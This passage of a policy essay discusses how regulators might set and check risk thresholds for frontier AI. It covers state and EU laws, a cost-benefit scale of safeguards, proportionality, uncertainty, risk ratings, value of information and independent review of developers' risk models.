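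New York's law originally applied only to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced this cost requirement with California's definitions. Developers in New York will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

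Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it will require large developers to have annual independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a compliance audit. Such an audit can show that a developer did what it promised, but a developer could pass it with a framework that tolerates too much risk. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*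 (2026) lists no duty to estimate a numerical probability.

The EU comes closer to asking for one. The AI Act requires the measures in its codes of practice to be proportionate to the risks and to take account of their severity and probability. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 2025 draft of the code for general-purpose models also called for risk tiers. But neither the Act nor the code sets a figure above which a risk is unacceptable.

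Compute can also be a poor filter for specialised models. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, examine ESM3, a protein-design model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The European Commission can designate smaller models because of their capabilities, but only if they are general-purpose, and its non-binding guidelines associate that term with generating language. ESM3 would therefore probably escape these duties even if it greatly increased biological risk. Researchers disagree about whether such tools greatly increase that risk.

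Revenue is a better guide to what a company can afford than to how dangerous its model is. The Californian legislature accepted this compromise to spare smaller companies, while acknowledging that those companies' models might pose significant risks in future. A larger gap is that the laws in California and New York hardly distinguish between release conditions, so a developer that publishes its model's weights has much the same duties as one that offers the same model through its own servers.

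Company policies focus more on what models can do. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared, OpenAI's lower cyber threshold covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and its higher one covers those that can do so against hardened targets with little or no human help. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on added expected harm, so a model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google DeepMind's, for example if few attackers could get access to it. Google DeepMind's wording is closest to a risk threshold, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing how much harm counts as severe. Anthropic no longer has a separate threshold for cyber attacks, though it still tests for the relevant abilities.

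### An illustrative scale

Caputo and colleagues propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. Developers would repeat the assessment from before training until after release, and could move a system into a lower tier by adding safeguards. Developers should not release a system if no safeguards could make its risk acceptable.

The scale below applies this idea, starting from the harm a model would add if it had downloadable weights and no safeguards. Every cost and percentage is an assumption, and the costs include what ordinary users lose. The last column divides each duty's cost by the share of harm the duty prevents.

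| Duty, in the order added | Extra cost a year | Extra share of harm prevented | Worth its cost if added harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents and risk assessments | $200,000 | 1% | $20 million a year |
| Pay for outside tests and audits | $4 million | 4% | $100 million |
| Keep the weights private, refuse dangerous requests and monitor use | $850 million | 85% | $1 billion |
| Serve only vetted customers | $1.8 billion | 9% | $20 billion |

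Reporting costs so little that a regulator could require it without estimating any probabilities. Vetting customers is expensive and prevents only a small share of the original harm, because earlier safeguards have already stopped most of it. If vetting came first, it would prevent a larger share of the harm, and the other safeguards would prevent less.

An AI model that helps novices as much as the laboratory trial's central estimate would add about 380 expected deaths a year in Righetti's risk model, or $3.3 billion at his valuation. The first three duties are then worth their cost. For example, private weights, refusals and monitoring would prevent $2.8 billion of harm for $850 million. Vetting would prevent only another $300 million of harm for $1.8 billion. In Righetti's full AI scenario, an AI model would add about 24,400 deaths a year, or $213 billion, so vetting would prevent $19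 billion of harm and easily justify its cost.

If attempts are 30 times rarer than he assumes, the two figures fall to $110 million and $7.1 billion, and each model drops by just one duty. Fairly large errors can have a limited effect because the scale's thresholds are far apart, although a small error could still change the duties for a model close to a threshold.

ALARP would give a different answer in one of these cases. If a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at three times the benefit, vetting would be required once added harm exceeded $6.7 billion. The model with $7.1 billion in added harm would therefore need vetting, even though the cost is almost three times the benefit.

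A regulator also has to check the harm that remains. After all four duties, 1% remains, or about 240 deaths a year for the model in Righetti's full scenario. That is above the invented limit of 100, so the developer should not release the model even to vetted customers. An ability threshold of 13 percentage points would have allowed the release, because it was based only on the extra science graduates who succeed. In the full scenario, AI also helps other groups and encourages more people to try. A direct estimate of the total risk can reveal such gaps, which is a good reason to keep it as an alarm.

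### Suitability, necessity and balance

Courts may still strike down a duty that passes a cost-benefit analysis. European law generally requires measures that restrict people's rights to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, propose applying a proportionality test to the AI Act, because its four broad risk categories depend on where people use an AI system rather than on a clear assessment of the risk in each case. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, treats proportionality and precaution as the two principles behind the Act's advance controls.

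A measure is suitable if it helps to achieve its aim. Vetting one company's customers helps less if a rival offers an equally capable model to everyone. If 80% of the attackers that vetting turns away would switch to the rival, vetting prevents a fifth as much harm, and the added harm needed to justify its cost rises from $20 billion to $100 billion. The duty would still be suitable, since it prevents some harm, but it would be harder to defend as balanced. Applying the same duty to every comparable model would solve most of this problem. Anterola and colleagues argue similarly for common minimum thresholds, which would reduce the pressure on companies to match the weakest competitor.

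A measure is necessary if no less restrictive one would work about as well. Suppose the developer lets everyone use the model but requires vetting for advanced biology. This costs $300 million instead of $1.8 billion and prevents 8% of the original harm instead of 9%. The developer would argue that it achieves nearly all of the benefit. The regulator could reply that it leaves twice as much harm, 2% instead of 1%. Both descriptions are correct, so a court applying the necessity test would first have to decide whether to compare the harm prevented or the harm that remains.

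If the court decided that the narrower measure was not equally effective, it would still have to ask whether full vetting was balanced. Full vetting costs another $1.5 billion and prevents another 1% of the harm, so on cost alone it is justified only if the model adds more than $150 billion of harm a year. That is true of Righetti's full scenario ($213 billion) but not of the same scenario with attempts 30 times rarer ($7.1 billion). Requiring full vetting in the second case would cost $1.5 billion to prevent $71 million of harm.

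Money covers only part of this balance. Restrictions on downloadable weights also affect the freedom to publish and do research, and a court can't simply convert these into dollars. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy expresses the balance as a ratio:

weight = (interference with right X × importance of X) / (benefit to right Y × importance of Y)

A ratio above 1 counts against the measure. The inputs are judgements, such as whether an interference is light or serious, so the formula makes a court's reasoning easier to follow but doesn't remove its discretion. The risk estimate is used to assess the benefit to Y, which here is the protection of life. A ban on downloadable weights might seriously interfere with research however many deaths it prevents, but its benefit is far greater if it prevents 20,000 expected deaths a year than if it prevents two.

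## Regulating when the estimate spans orders of magnitude

Suppose a regulator tolerates 100 added deaths a year from one AI model. The best available risk model gives a median of 40 expected deaths a year, with a 90% credible interval from 2 to 800. If the estimate is lognormal, its mean is about 210, and the true figure has a 31% chance of exceeding the limit. The regulator would allow the release if it went by the median, but not if it went by the mean. These figures are invented, but real intervals are about as wide. Righetti's interval for expected deaths with AI spans a factor of about 250, and his median expert reviewer's spans a factor of 1,100. With no past attacks to learn from, analysts are unlikely to narrow such intervals before the regulator has to decide.

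### Acting on a high percentile

A cautious regulator could require safeguards whenever a high percentile of the estimate exceeds the limit. In the example, the 95th percentile is 800 deaths, eight times the limit. As with the possible limit on biological uplift, better evidence can reduce a developer's duties. If new data left the median at 40 but narrowed the interval to 16–100 deaths, the model would just meet the limit. Caputo and colleagues recommend a similar safety buffer, which shrinks as measurement error falls and grows as the potential harm becomes more serious.

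But a percentile can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model has a median of 300 deaths and an interval from 150 to 600. Its 95th percentile is lower than the first model's (600 rather than 800), but its mean is higher (about 330 rather than 210). A regulator using the 95th percentile would put the stricter duties on the first model, even though it expects that model to do less harm.

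A percentile also doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it could be. Banks have the same problem with value at risk, the loss a portfolio will not exceed on, say, 95% of days. Touzet and colleagues explain that banks can supplement it with expected shortfall, the average loss on the remaining 5% of days. For the first AI model, the average over the worst 5% of the distribution is about 2,400 deaths a year, three times the 95th percentile.

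The rule also rewards overconfidence. A developer could meet the limit without any new data by reporting a narrower interval than its evidence supports.

### When a developer cannot rule out an ability

A regulator can avoid estimating the probability of harm by requiring safeguards unless the developer shows that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added safeguards voluntarily because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The main advantage of such a precautionary trigger is that it gives developers a reason to test their models. A developer that skips the tests has to accept the safeguards, whereas it would benefit from not testing if the regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous.

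The rule needs to state how large an effect the developer must rule out, and with what confidence. The laboratory trial with 153 novices ruled out a rise of ten percentage points in their success rate, but not a rise of five. If 6% of novices succeed without AI and AI makes no difference, a trial would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point rise with 95% confidence. Ruling out a one-point rise would take about 7,000 in each group.

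Unless it specifies a minimum effect size, the trigger could apply to almost any model, because no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. It also doesn't account for the burden the safeguards impose, so it is better suited to safeguards whose burden is small compared with the possible harm, such as monitoring for dangerous requests, than to closing a model to the public indefinitely.

### Fixed rules alongside probabilities

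Older industries rarely let a probability decide everything. Touzet and colleagues compared how five of them combine fixed requirements with probabilistic assessment.

| Industry | Fixed part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand a set list of severe accidents | Chances of core damage, a radioactive release and harm to the public |
| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ratings of hazards by likelihood and severity |
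| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulated losses in money |
| Finance | Banks must withstand a set recession or market crash | Losses at a stated probability |
| US Navy submarines | Evidence from tests and measurements must show that the hull will stay watertight | Used selectively, for example for new battery systems |

The fixed part protects against errors in the probabilities. A nuclear operator has to show that the emergency cooling works after a major pipe breaks, even if the most important remaining safety system also fails. The operator cannot avoid this by arguing that the combination is very unlikely. The submarine programme goes furthest and does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification, because inspectors cannot verify them.

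Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that the only acceptable probability is zero, and that regulators should require proof of safety against them. They acknowledge that nobody can prove this for current AI models, and call for research into systems that developers could prove safe. In the meantime, zero is not a practical standard, since none of the five industries achieves it.

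Regulators can still set fixed rules for what developers do. They could prohibit publishing the weights of any model that passes a certain test, or adapt the nuclear rule by requiring a developer to show that it would still detect and stop an attacker who has got past the model's refusals. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without estimating how often attacks happen.

A fixed list of scenarios includes only what the people who wrote it thought of. Aviation regulators began moving towards probabilistic methods in the late 1990s because aircraft that complied with every design rule could still crash through a combination of human, procedural and technical failures. A fixed list also depends on an unstated judgement about probability, because somebody has to decide which accidents are credible enough to include.

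### Ratings instead of numbers

Analysts who can't defend a number may still be able to say which of two things looks more dangerous. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this for AI-enabled biological tools, which are specialised models for tasks such as designing proteins. They identified 1,131 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*). They scored each of these on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the scores into a rating. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools were red, meaning high concern, and 15 were amber, meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

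Such an index is useful because compute thresholds can miss specialised tools like the protein-design model ESM3. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that many research groups in different countries develop these tools, which makes self-regulation less likely to succeed. The ratings let a regulator start with 13 tools instead of 1,131.

But colour ratings have no units. If each red tool adds ten expected deaths a year and each amber tool adds nine, the regulator should treat them almost alike. If they add 1,000 and one, nearly all the effort should go to the red tools. The ratings would be the same in both cases, so the regulator can't use them to decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

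Ratings also go out of date. Zakaria warns that the risk from a biological tool changes when someone connects it to a general-purpose AI model that can plan and repeat experiments, so a rating of the tool alone may be too low. RAND says existing assessments are mostly static and is building an observatory to update them continuously. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to rate their own tools, though this will not certify that a tool is safe.

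For harms too uncertain to quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest basing the tiers on scenarios. The top tier is a harmful scenario that has fully occurred, and lower tiers are partial versions of it. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, but for an epidemic the regulator would need to act well before the top tier.

### Asking insurers to price written scenarios

Insurers regularly estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under an American terrorism insurance law, they must estimate their payouts for a hypothetical attack that the government describes in detail, including its place and time. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes extending this practice to AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate each scenario's probability and losses. An agency would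 add the results to a running total, publish them and commission the next scenario.

The method aims to reduce the harm that analysts leave out because they never considered it. Carpenter and colleagues express this omission, in effect, as

omitted harm = Σₖ (1 − πₖ) × λₖ × ξₖ

λₖ is the yearly frequency of scenario k, ξₖ is its average loss, and πₖ is the probability that analysts would have allowed for it anyway. If a scenario happens on average once in 1,000 years, costs $10 billion, and had a 30% chance of being allowed for anyway, the expected omission is $7 million a year. Another round is worthwhile if its expected benefits, including ideas for new safeguards, exceed the cost of writing and pricing the scenario.

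Keeping the writers and underwriters apart also guards against exaggeration, because an underwriter can more easily give a frightening scenario a low probability if someone else wrote it. Carpenter and colleagues warn that one horrific scenario should not automatically lead to the strictest response.

It is less clear whether underwriters could estimate the probabilities. In the American exercise, insurers estimate losses assuming that the attack happens, so it doesn't test whether they can judge how likely one is. For biological misuse, they would have no more data on attempts than anyone else. The people who write the scenarios may also favour dramatic or familiar ones, and attackers could learn from those that are published. Regulators could therefore use underwriters to estimate economic losses and other specialists to estimate how often attempts occur.

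### Paying for the study most likely to change the decision

A regulator can also fund studies to reduce the uncertainty. A study's value of information is how much it is expected to improve the decision, which is zero if no possible result would change that decision.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that an AI model adds $100 million of harm a year and a 20% chance that it adds $10 billion. Limiting the model to vetted customers costs $1 billion a year, including what other users lose, and prevents 90% of the harm. The table shows the remaining harm plus the cost of any restriction.

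| Choice | If the model adds $100 million | If the model adds $10 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public access | $100 million | $10 billion | $2.08 billion |
| Vetted access | $1.01 billion | $2 billion | $1.21 billion |
| Best choice after a perfect study | $100 million | $2 billion | $480 million |

Without a study, the regulator should restrict access. A perfect study would save about $730 million a year on average, because in four cases out of five it would show that the restriction was unnecessary.

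Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a study correctly identifies a model that adds $10 billion 90% of the time, but raises a false alarm for a model that adds $100 million 20% of the time. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the model adds $10 billion falls from 20% to 3%, and the regulator can allow public access. With this study, the average cost is about $790 million, so the study is worth about $420 million a year. A study that is wrong 40% of the time in both directions is worth nothing, because the regulator would restrict access whether or not it raised an alarm. Even without an alarm, the chance of the higher figure would be 14%, and restriction costs less on average than public access whenever that chance is above about 10%.

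The most useful study is one whose result could change the decision, and that is not always a study of the most uncertain input. On the illustrative scale of duties, vetting is worth its cost in Righetti's full scenario but not if attempts are 30 times rarer than he assumes. A search of police and intelligence records for unreported attempts could therefore change the decision. If his other inputs are right, learning that an epidemic would kill half as many people as he assumes would not change it, because the added harm would still be about $107 billion a year, far above the $20 billion at which vetting pays for itself.

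Studies can help with preparing defences as well as with deciding about release. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, poor knowledge of what AI models can do and how much biological harm they could enable makes it harder to prepare defences.

### What caution costs

These comparisons are sound only if they include everything lost through a restriction. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* lists faster drug discovery, more efficient mRNA design and individualised cell therapies among the benefits of combining AI with biotechnology. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, Rivera and Mackelprang (2025) point out that AI tools for biology could contribute to vaccine development as well as to misuse. A restriction that slows vaccine research could make an epidemic deadlier, whether or not an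 attacker caused it.

Suppose that restricting the model with a mean of 210 expected deaths a year would prevent 90% of them, or 189 a year. The restriction also has a 10% chance of causing a three-month delay to a new medicine that will save 10,000 lives a year, which adds 250 expected deaths. This is more than the 189 deaths the restriction would prevent in its first year but fewer than the 378 it would prevent over two years, because the delay happens only once and the misuse risk recurs every year.

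Caputo and colleagues found such benefits so hard to measure that they recommend concentrating on harm until the methods improve. That is understandable, but a rough range would be better than leaving the benefits out, which treats them as zero and so favours restriction.

Delaying safeguards does a different kind of harm. If a developer hosts the model itself, the harm is limited to what happens before the regulator steps in, but nobody can recall downloadable weights. This is a good reason to postpone their release while a decisive study is under way, provided that the study has a deadline. Postponing release can also harm patients, who can't recover the lost time, so medical and defensive researchers should have access to the model during the wait.

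Regulators can also restrict fewer tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concentrates on tools that contribute materially to biological design and engineering, and leaves many defensive and analytic tools outside its main focus. A regulator who made the same distinction would leave much useful research unrestricted, although some tools belong in both groups.

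### How a reviewer checks a developer's model

All of these methods are easy to misuse if only the developer can see how it arrived at its estimate. A reviewer first needs a list of every input, with its range, its source and the reason for choosing it. Righetti published most of his inputs, so readers can find the mistakes in them.

Omitted scenarios are harder to find than wrong numbers. A reviewer can list scenarios before reading the developer's list and then compare the two. Suppose the developer has 20 scenarios, the reviewer has 15, and ten appear on both lists. The reviewer found half of the developer's scenarios. If the reviewer also found half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total, and about five are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. The missing scenarios could also matter more than all the rest.

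For inputs that rest on judgement, the reviewer needs a second panel of experts whom the developer did not choose and who have not seen the developer's figures. The reviewer should then rerun the model with altered inputs, for example with attempts ten times rarer and ten times more common, to find any input that would change the required safeguards.

An estimate also needs an expiry date. Caputo and colleagues recommend reassessing released models when a capable new group of attackers appears, when someone discovers a new way around safeguards, or when new techniques make an old model more capable. A regulator could set a fixed interval, such as six months, and require an earlier revision if any of these happens.

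Some details of biological scenarios are too dangerous to publish. RAND's planned observatory would put summaries on a public website and reserve detailed assessments for trusted government users, which would leave outsiders unable to check the ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the existing index does not even name the tools it assessed. As a compromise, a developer could publish the numerical inputs and show the hazardous reasoning to reviewers with security clearance. The reviewers would then publish their own estimates for the same inputs. A large gap between the two sets of numbers would alert the public to a problem without revealing its details.

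### What companies publish, and who should build the model

Company safety frameworks contain little that a reviewer could check in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

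Meta scored 41% on risk modelling, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or causal pathways, and no company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. Some had parts of what a reviewer would need. For example, xAI specified a level of harm from misuse (more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage), but no company combined severity with a probability to state how much risk it would accept. Most thresholds used undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift".

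The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good private models would still score badly. Stelling and colleagues did the work at SaferAI, which used its own proposed framework as the benchmark. SaferAI had also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third. Other assessors rank some of the companies differently. The absence of published probabilities is a more robust finding than the exact percentages because readers can check it in the companies' documents, although some of those documents have since been revised.

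Publishing the numbers would not be enough, because a developer benefits from low ones. Suppose the estimate with a 95th percentile of 800 deaths is the product of five inputs. If the developer lowers each input by 35%, the 95th percentile falls to about 93 and the model meets the limit of 100. Experts often disagree by far more than 35%, so a reviewer checking the inputs one at a time might not object to any of them.

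Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. This uses developers' knowledge of their own systems. But in the example, the auditor would have to challenge several individually plausible numbers at once. The regulator should at least choose the auditor, because one who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient.

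It would be better to divide the work of estimating the inputs. The number of potential attackers, how often they would try without AI, and how many people an epidemic would kill do not depend on which company built the AI model. A public body could estimate these once for all developers, using intelligence that companies don't have. Each developer would supply only the inputs specific to its model, such as test results and the effectiveness of its safeguards, and outside testers would check them. If a developer controlled two of the five inputs and lowered both by 35%, the 95th percentile would fall only from 800 to 338, still well over the limit.

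The submarine programme separates responsibilities in a similar way, so inspectors can check design, materials and construction independently. For AI, different people could write the scenarios, test the model and estimate the probabilities.

A public body has its own biases. Officials who expect to be blamed for a disaster may prefer high estimates, while a government that wants a strong AI industry may prefer low ones. The Atomic Energy Commission faced this conflict of interest when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Caputo and colleagues call for independent institutions with expertise in AI risk, and warn that companies could gain undue influence over auditors and regulators. If developers shared a set of inputs, any mistake in it would affect all their estimates, so the inputs would also need an independent check.
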